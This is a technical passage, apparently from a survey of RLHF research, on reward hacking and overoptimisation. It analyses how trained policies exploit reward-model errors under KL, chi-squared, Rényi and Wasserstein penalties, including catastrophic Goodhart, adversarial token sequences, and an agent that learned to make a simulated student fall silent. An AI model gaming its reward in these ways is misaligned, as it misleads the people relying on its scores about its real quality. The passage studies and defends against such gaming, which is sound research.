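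A language model with a length limit cannot strictly have heavy-tailed rewards, because it can produce only finitely many responses, so their rewards have a maximum. But a penalty strong enough to prevent the hack can still prevent almost all useful learning. If the rare responses in the first example all score exactly 10⁶, the tilted policy mostly produces them unless β exceeds about 10⁶ / ln 10¹² ≈ 36,000. At that β, training makes a good answer with a reward of 1 only 0.003% more likely relative to an answer with a reward of 0.

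Training would still have to find the hack, which the reference policy would produce only about once in a trillion samples. The danger is greater when moderately bad responses score well and lead the policy towards worse ones.

### Light tails and dependent errors

Light-tailed error does much less damage if it is also independent of the true reward. If the proxy is X + V, where X is the error and V is the true reward, the KL-optimal policy reweights each response's probability by e^(X/β) × e^(V/β). When X and V are independent under the reference policy, the first factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy gets the same true reward as if it had been trained on V itself at the same β. Lowering β then always increases the true reward, without limit if V has no upper bound. For example, if X and V are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, then β = 0.5 raises the true reward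 by 2 with a KL divergence of 4 nats, half of which comes from raising the error. This argument needs tails that fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do, because otherwise no optimal policy exists when β is small.

Independence is a strong assumption, and seemingly mild departures from it can undo the result. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and neither the reward nor the error is heavy-tailed. But only the middling responses can have a positive error, so they account for nearly all of the highest scores. As optimisation increases, the average true reward levels off at 1 (the paper gives the limit as 0). Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence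 explains why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though reward models look light-tailed.

In practice, a reward model's errors do seem to depend on the quality of the response. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored 10,000 responses to each of a large set of mathematics and coding problems with six reward models. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score but the scores of wrong answers varied more. As n grows, best-of-n depends more on the highest scores, where this greater variation gives wrong answers the advantage.

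The experiment concerned best-of-n, but the tilting formula gives the equivalent for a KL penalty if we treat the scores as normal. With one reward model, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems averaged −2.8 with a variance of 0.49, while wrong answers averaged −4.0 with a variance of 1.4. Tilting changes the log-odds of a correct answer by

$$\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\beta}-\frac{\sigma_w^2-\sigma_c^2}{2\beta^2}=\frac{1.2}{\beta}-\frac{0.455}{\beta^2},$$

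where μ and σ² are the means and variances for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. The best choice, β ≈ 0.76, multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Below β ≈ 0.38 the policy is less likely to be right than before training. Tuning helps here, but it cannot get past a modest ceiling, and the scores have perfectly ordinary tails.

### What reward tails look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor model of any real reference policy.

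Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.01 × (2.24 − 0.33) ≈ 0.019 in average reward. Such a small gain for so much KL is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, although a stronger search might find sequences that gain more reward for less KL.

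Later measurements have also mostly found light tails. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 completions from each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. The upper tails of the scores closely followed a normal curve. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes open reward models as often looking light-tailed on familiar prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) finds heavy tails for some prompts, but it calls a bounded reward heavy-tailed when many responses score close to the maximum, so these results do not point to catastrophic Goodhart.

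Measuring tails is also error-prone. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimates the tail index of toxicity scores, which is positive for heavy tails and near zero for exponential-like ones. With 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 the difference was 0.009. Scores bounded between 0 and 1 gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which suggest very heavy tails, but after a transformation removed the bounds, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a standard tail distribution or check whether their conclusion held across thresholds. Since small samples and bounded scores both created false heavy tails in Zhou's tests, these errors are a better reason to doubt a future report of heavy tails than to doubt the light tails found so far.

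A more serious limit is that a few thousand samples contain no information about one-in-a-trillion responses. Optimisation can also lead a policy to responses whose scores are distributed differently. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to attack a Skywork reward model with token sequences that did not have to make sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the right tail of the rewards grew heavier than that of a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. This is not a confirmed case of catastrophic Goodhart, because the tails were those of the trained policy and the theorem concerns the reference policy. But it does show that a test that finds light tails before training may not hold for the trained policy.

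Zhang and colleagues tested KL-penalised training on heavy-tailed rewards, which they created by raising the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes. With β = 1, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Stretching the scores also weakened the penalty relative to the largest rewards, which may account for part of the collapse. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to large density ratios, avoided the collapse.

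### Small average error, large loss

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out responses, but they care about regret, the true reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best available policy. A reward model with low error can still lead to high regret, because training changes which responses the policy tends to produce. This is sometimes called an error–regret mismatch.

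An inequality relates the reward error under the two policies. Write r̂ for the proxy reward and r for the true reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r-r|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\hat r-r)^2}.$$

The last factor is the typical error on the reference policy's responses, which a test set can estimate. The other factor, the square root of the average density ratio, is how much training can magnify that error. Hsu and colleagues include this product in a bound on regret, along with a term that grows when the reference policy covers the best responses poorly. In the three-response example, the typical error is √(0.001 × 10²) = √0.1 ≈ 0.32. A policy that always gives the hack has an average ratio of 1,000, so the product is √1000 × √0.1 = 10, exactly the amount by which the proxy overrates the hack.

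The KL can be tiny even when the average ratio is very large. The policy above with a KL of 0.0017 nats has an average ratio of about 10,000. Some researchers therefore penalise the average ratio itself.

For any β fixed in advance, a reward model can be nearly perfect on average and still ruin the KL-optimal policy. Suppose one bad response has reference probability p, a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 2β ln(1/p), while every other response has true and proxy rewards of 0. The KL-optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(proxy reward/β) and then normalises. For the bad response this factor is 1/p², so its weight becomes 1/p, against roughly 1 for all other responses combined. As p shrinks, the policy gives the bad response almost every time, even though the reward model's average error under the reference policy goes to zero.

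With β = 0.05 and p = one in a million, a proxy reward of only 1.38 is enough to make the trained policy give the bad response in all but about one in a million samples. The average error is only about 0.0000024, and a test set of 100,000 responses has a 10% chance of containing the bad response. Raising β to 0.2 would reduce the bad response's frequency to 0.1%, but it would also slow useful learning, and a developer who has not seen the error has no way to know that the higher β is necessary.

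For a given reference policy, a small enough error in the reward model guarantees low regret. If the typical error is ε, the reward for a response with probability p can be off by at most ε/√p. But language models give most responses tiny probabilities. At p = 10⁻¹², the limit is a million times ε, which rules out very little.

This reward model was built to be more misleading than real ones, and the example doesn't show how often such errors occur. But ordinary testing cannot find some errors. The coding grader in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had a flaw that the untrained model never exploited, so no sample of that model's answers could have revealed it.

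### When the reference policy is itself an imitation

The last difficulty is with the reference policy. Language models learn to imitate human text, so the reference policy at best approximates people we might trust.

A policy can be close to an imitator of trusted people without being close to the people themselves, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows with a simple example. Suppose the people never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5% but otherwise matches them. The KL divergence of the people from the imitator is −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.005 nats, so the imitator does very well on the measure that imitation training minimises. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

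The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations, and gives each an initial weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. For any program that predicts the demonstrators well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Both fit the demonstrations equally well, because the event has never occurred. The second program is longer only by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a target level of performance, plus a constant. If that takes 30 extra bits, the imitator must give the switched behaviour at least about 2⁻³⁰ of the probability it gives the ordinary behaviour. Once the event happens, an agent can follow the near-optimal policy with a total KL of at most 30 ln 2 ≈ 21 nats.

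This total covers the agent's whole remaining life, however long that is, so the KL per action can be close to zero. More demonstrations help very little. They leave fewer simple events unseen, but the complexity of the simplest unseen event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The paper compares this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. If the reward is imperfect and the near-optimal policy is dangerous, the penalty offers little protection in situations the demonstrations never covered.

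The researchers looked for a related effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a 256-token conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral was both the student and the reference policy. A constant KL penalty was again either too weak to restrain the agent or too strong to let it learn, so they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

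With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence left room for many such replies. The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish the pattern, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's conversations to this agent's 89% of the time, and to those of agents with a 10-nat budget 85% of the time. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token, so a low average per token can hide a complete change of behaviour.

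The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would hardly ever follow, while incurring only a small KL penalty. But the pattern here was silence, which is condescending at worst, and the agent did not need an unprecedented event to discover it. Mixtral is also far from the theorem's ideal imitator, and ordinary RLHF trains on short, separate responses, so an agent cannot wait long for an opportunity. The theorem applies more naturally to agents that run for a long time and plan well, and the conversation experiment is the more relevant warning for today's chat models.

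The paper proposes a different kind of imitator as the reference. This imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrators' behaviour, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. As long as the correct explanation stays in the set, which happens with high probability if the set is large enough, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. Any policy within a given KL of the imitator is then within the same KL of the demonstrators, and cannot do anything that they would never do.

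With this protection, the agent depends on human help, especially early on, though the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero over time. It also gives up any strategy that people would never use, including good ones. The biggest drawback is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate the set of explanations, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

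## Does a chi-squared penalty protect better than KL?

The KL penalty is weak against rare, badly overrated responses because it grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, while a chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. In the three-response example, switching to chi-squared raises the best achievable true reward from 0.108 to 0.714. The chi-squared penalty also supports a stronger guarantee about true reward. Experiments with language models show a smaller benefit, mostly a greater tolerance for a badly chosen β or for training too long.

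### Penalising the ratio itself

Write ρ(y) for the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) of a response to one prompt. The chi-squared divergence is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\rho-1)^2\big]=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\rho]-1\big).$$

The two expressions are equal because the average of ρ² over the reference policy's responses equals the average of ρ over the trained policy's responses. Training with the penalty maximises the expected proxy reward minus β times this divergence. Some papers leave out the factor of ½, so their β is on a different scale.

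If a policy always gives one response, and that response has probability p under the reference policy, the average ratio is 1/p. If the response were ten times rarer under the reference policy, the chi-squared penalty would be about ten times larger, while a KL penalty would grow by only 2.3β. In the three-response example, the chi-squared penalty is 499.5β for always giving the hack and 4.5β for always giving the good answer. The hack's proxy reward is 4 points higher, so always hacking beats always giving the good answer only if β is below about 0.008, compared with 0.87 for a KL penalty.

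Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\Big\{0,\;1+\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. As long as no response reaches zero, λ is just the reference policy's average proxy reward, 0.105 in this example. The density ratio now rises in a straight line with the reward, where under a KL penalty it rises exponentially.

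| β | Good answer | Hack | Average density ratio | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 19.0% | 0.6% | 1.1 | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 54.8% | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.675 | 0.420 |
| 0.105 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 11.3 | 1.190 | 0.714 |
| 0.05 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 16.2 | 1.356 | 0.465 |
| 0.02 | 79.2% | 20.8% | 49.5 | 1.832 | −0.248 |
| 0.004 | 0% | 100% | 1,000 | 5 | −5 |

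At β = 0.105 the density ratio is 9.5 for the good answer and 47.6 for the hack. The hack's ratio is five times as large because its score is five times as high. Since the hack started out a hundred times rarer, it ends up with a twentieth of the good answer's probability. Under a KL penalty, the hack's multiplier would instead be the good answer's multiplier raised to the fifth power.

This policy's KL from the reference policy is 2.3 nats. A KL-penalised policy with the same KL (at β ≈ 0.73) has a true reward of −1.93, so staying closer to the reference does not by itself explain this policy's result.

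As long as every response keeps some probability, the trained policy's expected true reward equals the reference policy's plus Cov(proxy, true)/β, with the covariance taken over the reference policy's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward under the reference policy, so training on such a proxy helps at every β in this range. In this example, the range ends at β = 0.105, where the ordinary answer's probability reaches zero. Below that, weakening the penalty only moves probability from the good answer to the hack, and training does worse than no training once β drops below about 0.028. The proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so it is no better a guide to the right β than before.

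The chi-squared penalty protects against a hack only if the hack is rare. If the reference policy gave the hack more than about 0.36% of the time, the covariance would be negative and the penalty could at best limit the harm from training. The penalty also does no better than KL when a checking program accepts a wrong answer. Under both penalties, the density ratio depends only on the reward, so right and wrong answers with the same reward keep their original odds.

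Stronger protection against rare hacks also makes the policy less able to exploit rare improvements. Suppose the rare response were a brilliant answer, truly worth 5, instead of a hack. The chi-squared policy at β = 0.105 would then earn 1.19, while the KL policy at β = 0.5 would earn 4.69. Lowering the chi-squared β to 0.004 would recover the brilliant answer, but at that setting the policy would always hack if the rare response were a hack.

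### Why the average ratio is the right quantity

The inequality in the previous section limits a reward model's average error on the responses of a policy π to at most ε√C_π, where ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference policy's responses and C_π is the average density ratio of π. The bound is exact when the size of the error is proportional to the density ratio, so improving it requires knowing more about where the errors lie. Since C_π is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, a chi-squared penalty directly limits how much training can magnify the reward model's errors. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a version of the bound for differences in reward between two responses, because preference data reveal only differences.

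Theorists call C_π a coverage coefficient, and a low value means good coverage: the reference policy often produces what π would produce.

If training simply maximises the proxy reward, the trained policy π̂ falls short of a better policy π\* in true reward by at most ε√C_π\* + ε√C_π̂. The first term allows for underrating π\* and the second for overrating π̂. Nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce, so such a guarantee requires good coverage of every policy it might produce.

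A chi-squared penalty removes that requirement. Because π̂ has the highest penalised score, its proxy reward can fall short of π\*'s by at most β(C_π\* − C_π̂)/2. Adding the reward model's errors gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}+\frac{\beta C_{\pi^*}}{2}+\Big(\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}}-\frac{\beta C_{\hat\pi}}{2}\Big)\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}+\frac{\beta C_{\pi^*}}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta},$$

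where J is the average true reward. The bracket never exceeds ε²/2β, however large C_π̂ becomes, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the possible overrating. This is a form of pessimism, since the objective marks a policy down in line with how wrong its score might be. Only the coverage of the one good policy remains, and with β = ε/√C_π\* the shortfall is at most 2ε√C_π\*.

In the three-response example, ε is about 0.32 and always giving the good answer has a coverage coefficient of 10, so this formula gives β = 0.1. The resulting policy has a true reward of 0.70, close to the best possible. The bound is loose, since it guarantees only a true reward of at least −1, but it leads to a good choice of β here. However, a developer who could calculate ε exactly would already know about the hack.

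### From DPO to χPO

Huang and colleagues build this idea into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. DPO begins with the KL-optimal policy, for which r(y) = β log ρ(y) plus a constant. If a policy determines a reward in this way, the Bradley–Terry model can be fitted by adjusting the policy itself. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, DPO maximises

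$$\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_+)-\beta\log\rho(y_-)\big).$$

The obvious next step is to repeat this with a chi-squared penalty, but the chi-squared optimum can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, as it does with the ordinary answer above. All responses at zero look the same, so the policy no longer reveals their rewards. Huang and colleagues therefore penalise the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, and the optimal policy satisfies

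$$r(y)=\beta\,\big(\rho(y)+\log\rho(y)\big)+\text{constant}.$$

Their algorithm, χPO, is DPO with log ρ replaced by ρ + log ρ, which changes one line of code. It also clips the difference between the two implied rewards so that a very large ratio cannot dominate the fit. The KL part can have any positive weight up to that of the chi-squared part without weakening their guarantee. But it does lower the best achievable true reward in the three-response example, where the equally weighted mixture peaks at about 0.58, near β = 0.07.

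The main theorem concerns n labelled pairs and true rewards between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constant factors, χPO's shortfall against every policy π\* at once is at most

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C_{\pi^*}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

Here |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and V bounds the differences between implied rewards. The three terms arise as in the short derivation above. With the best β for a given π\*, only a term like the first remains, so halving the shortfall takes four times as much data. DPO's comparable guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy instead.

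The theorem assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, and that the model can represent the optimal policy for the mixed penalty. The factor e^{2R} is also large, about 22,000 at R = 5. Huang and colleagues say that all earlier results have it too, because it comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The best β depends on the unknown coverage of π\*, and they do not know how to choose β from data. A β chosen without knowing the coverage still carries a guarantee, but with C_π\* in place of its square root.

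If preferences do not come from an underlying score, for example because annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no algorithm can guarantee good results from data that are only known to cover one policy. Huang and colleagues prove this with two problems in which the best policy's density ratio never exceeds 2, but every algorithm does badly on at least one of them, however much data it has.

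### How far can a response's probability rise?

The two penalties differ most in the largest density ratio they allow. If rewards span a range R, a KL-optimal policy can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, while the mixed penalty limits this ratio to about 1 + R/β, up to constants. When R/β is 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. A low limit also makes it practical to sample from the policy by drawing from the reference policy and rejecting some draws.

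A chi-squared penalty prevents the failure in the previous section, where a nearly perfect reward model overrated a one-in-a-million bad response by just enough that a KL-penalised policy gave it almost every time. With the same β of 0.05, the bad response becomes only about 29 times as common under the chi-squared penalty as it was before optimisation, or about one response in 35,000.

Huang and colleagues also give an example with four responses. The reference policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled pairs, and otherwise gives a worthless answer. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0. With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then swap their values. If it does, a KL-optimal policy with β = 0.05 gives the worthless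 rare answer 96% of the time. The policy that is optimal for the mixed penalty gives it 0.5% of the time.

Raising β to 0.145 would make the KL policy give the safe answer 94% of the time in the four-response problem. But the same β has to be used for every prompt, and on a prompt with two equally common answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, it makes the KL policy pick the better answer only 67% of the time. The mixed penalty at β = 0.032 picks the better answer 85% of the time, and still gives the worthless rare answer less than 1% of the time in the four-response problem. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that no single β lets DPO avoid both failures.

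### How much does it help language models?

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline. The table gives the average win rate over three seeds, with its standard error:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
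| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At DPO's standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, DPO and χPO are indistinguishable. χPO does better when training runs longer or the penalty is much weaker, but its win rate also fell after four passes at β = 0.05.

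However, χPO's penalty is stronger than DPO's at the same β, because it adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty, and χPO's policies did stay much closer to the reference policy. The experiment did not include DPO with a β above 0.05, which might also have performed well after four passes. It therefore shows that χPO works much better than DPO when β is small, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

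Laidlaw and colleagues tuned each penalty separately. They trained language models by reinforcement learning against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The table shows the median over five seeds, with the standard deviation, at the best strength for each penalty:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
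| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |

Adding a penalty improved the result by more than 7 points, and using chi-squared instead of KL added another 0.13, about half the standard deviation of the KL results. With five seeds, that difference could easily be due to chance. The smaller spread between seeds is a more practical reason to choose chi-squared, since a developer usually trains a large model only once. Both results also depend on using the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, and a developer cannot measure the true reward during training. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound like the one above for behaviour over whole episodes, where the choice of penalty matters more.

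A third comparison, in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026), gave mixed results. Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with PPO and several penalties, choosing β separately for each. With GPT-4 as judge, the chi-squared model beat the KL model in 54% of comparisons on summarisation but only 34% on dialogue. The chi-squared model trained on dialogue scored slightly higher than the KL model on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation (4.14 against 4.00). Na and colleagues also found that training with penalties based on probability ratios was stable only in narrow ranges of β, which conflicts with the robustness that Huang and colleagues reported.

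One reason for the conflict may be that Na and colleagues applied the penalty to each token, while χPO uses the ratio for the whole response. The two are equivalent for KL because the logarithms of the token ratios add up to the logarithm of the response ratio. Chi-squared uses the ratios themselves, which multiply, so if every token in a 200-token response becomes 5% more probable, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more probable. This makes a whole-response chi-squared penalty extremely strict on long text. The sum of per-token penalties is much milder, so an experiment with one version is weak evidence about the other. When the changes are small and the tokens are close to independent, that sum is roughly the logarithm of the whole-response average ratio.

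Together, these experiments support using chi-squared to reduce the harm from a penalty that is too weak, but they do not show that it produces a noticeably better model than a well-tuned KL penalty.

### When the preference data come from another model

The guarantee for χPO assumes that the responses in the training data came from the reference policy. Developers often break this condition by training on existing datasets whose responses came from other models, so staying close to the reference policy no longer means staying close to the data. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove in *Sail into the Headwind* that χPO, DPO and several related methods can then fail in two ways.

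A bad response that appears only once or twice in the data may win its comparison by luck. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is one point lower still wins 27% of the time. Training then raises its probability, even if the data contain plenty of evidence about a better response. Rashidinejad and Tian show that, in a problem with three responses, the resulting loss in true reward exceeds 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 with a probability of at least 10%. The result holds for DPO at every β and for χPO at β up to 1/3.

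Bad luck can also make a good response look bad. If the reference policy already favours the best response but the data hardly include it, one lost comparison can teach the policy to avoid that response. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case in which the reference policy is already the best available and training makes it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. This holds for DPO at every β and for χPO up to β = 1. These results are consistent with the theorem of Huang and colleagues, which requires data from the reference policy, but they show how much that requirement matters.

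Rashidinejad and Tian also tested the methods on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. In one setup they trained a base model on an existing dataset, and in the other they trained an instruction-tuned model on preferences between its own responses. These are the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test, corrected for response length:

| Preference data | Before training | DPO | χPO |
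|---|---|---|---|
| Existing, HelpSteer2 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Existing, UltraFeedback | 4.8% | 22.5% | 13.2% |
| Model's own responses, HelpSteer2 prompts | 33.4% | 40.9% | 42.1% |
| Model's own responses, UltraFeedback prompts | 33.4% | 44.2% | 44.3% |

χPO did much worse than DPO on the existing datasets and about as well on the models' own responses. That fits the theory, although the starting model changed along with the source of the data, so the source may not be the whole explanation. On existing data, χPO's main problem seems to be that it learned too little. The best responses in those datasets may be very unlikely under the starting model, and a chi-squared penalty makes it expensive to learn them however well the data support them.

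Rashidinejad and Tian propose POWER-DL, a method that is pessimistic about responses the data cover poorly but does not penalise distance from the starting model as such. It also adjusts the preference labels during training so that rarely seen pairs have little effect. POWER-DL beat both DPO and χPO on this test in all four setups, with win rates of 27% to 32% on the existing datasets and 47% to 49% on the models' own responses.

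### Heavier tails and Rényi penalties

A chi-squared penalty also blocks many of the low-KL hacks behind catastrophic Goodhart. In the earlier table of heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of a reward above s was 1/s², a policy could add 100 to the average reward while its KL divergence shrank towards zero. The average density ratio is about 10,000 in every row, so the chi-squared penalty stays at about 5,000β. More generally, if σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, the average proxy reward can rise by at most σ√(C_π − 1), whatever the shape of the tail.

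That bound is useless if σ is infinite, which happens when the tail falls no faster than 1/s². If the tail falls more slowly than that, for example as 1/s^1.5, the average ratio needed for the same gain shrinks towards 1 as s grows, so the chi-squared penalty shrinks towards zero and fails in the same way as KL.

Rényi divergences extend the protection. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

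$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\rho^{\alpha-1}\big].$$

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1, equals the logarithm of the average density ratio at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as α grows. By the same calculation as for chi-squared, a bound on the divergence of order α controls tails that fall faster than 1/s^{α/(α−1)}, which is about 1/s^1.33 at α = 4.

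Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also bounds the gain in proxy reward when the reward's tail falls like exp(−s^θ). The bound grows roughly as the divergence to the power 1/θ, where θ is smaller for heavier tails. The best policy within the limit gives no probability to responses whose reward r is below some threshold t, and multiplies the reference probability of each other response by a factor proportional to (r − t)^{1/(α−1)}, where α is the order of the divergence. At order 2 this factor is linear in r, as in the chi-squared optimum, and at higher orders it rises more slowly for very high rewards.

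In the experiments with artificially stretched rewards, the gold score generally rose and then levelled off for every order from 2 to 10, without the collapse seen under KL. Orders 2 and 4 had the same effect in the attack with arbitrary token sequences. But all these runs used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so the Rényi penalties were stronger than the KL penalty as well as different in shape. A KL run with a larger β would have been a fairer comparison.

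A Rényi penalty also has a weakness that a Rényi limit does not. For a policy that always gives the same response, the Rényi divergence of every order equals the KL, log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of that response. The logarithm removes the steep growth that makes chi-squared effective against wholesale hacking. In the three-response example, the penalty for always giving the hack would again be only 6.9β. A Rényi penalty is better suited to hacks that are rare but extreme, as in catastrophic Goodhart.

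### Other ways to measure drift

KL and chi-squared are both f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the density ratio over the reference policy's responses. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse this family for online training, in which the developer keeps collecting new preference labels as the policy changes. They prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T for a wide range of divergences. The constant multiplying log T is smaller for the mixture of chi-squared and KL than for KL alone, and larger for forward KL, which swaps the roles of the two policies. Their theorem doesn't cover pure chi-squared, for the same reason that Huang and colleagues added a KL term.

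The smaller constant is weaker evidence for chi-squared than it seems, because Wu and colleagues measure each policy's shortfall by the penalised objective used to train it. The measure therefore changes with the penalty, and a smaller shortfall does not mean a higher true reward. Their experiments are also small simulations with ten possible actions. Wu and colleagues cite a proof that KL-penalised training on fixed data also needs the data to cover only one policy. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues only because the proof, too, defines success as a high penalised score.

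Na and colleagues propose a Wasserstein penalty, which measures how much probability has to move between tokens and how far, instead of using density ratios. The distances come from the reference model's token embeddings. If the reference policy would output "cat", switching to "kitten" is penalised less than switching to "table", whereas KL doesn't account for the tokens' meanings. In experiments with Gemma-2B, the Wasserstein model's win rate against the KL model, as judged by GPT-4, was 61% on summaries and 62% on dialogue, and training took only 2.5% longer per step.

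These gains are larger than chi-squared's in the same experiments, but the tests measured the quality of the tuned models, not their resistance to overoptimisation. A Wasserstein penalty allows more freedom to rephrase, and some reward hacks are changes in phrasing. Words with opposite meanings also often have similar embeddings, so the penalty may be small for a one-word change that makes a true sentence false.

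## When must the whole course of behaviour be held close, and not just each action?

Small changes to individual actions can add up over a long task. Suppose that at each step the reference policy has a probability of 0.0001 of doing something irreversible, such as deleting a file that has no backup, and that training raises this to 0.01. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions at that step is

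$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.9999}\approx 0.036\text{ nats},$$

which looks harmless. But over 100 steps, the chance of losing the file rises from 1% to 63%.

### Where a policy spends its time

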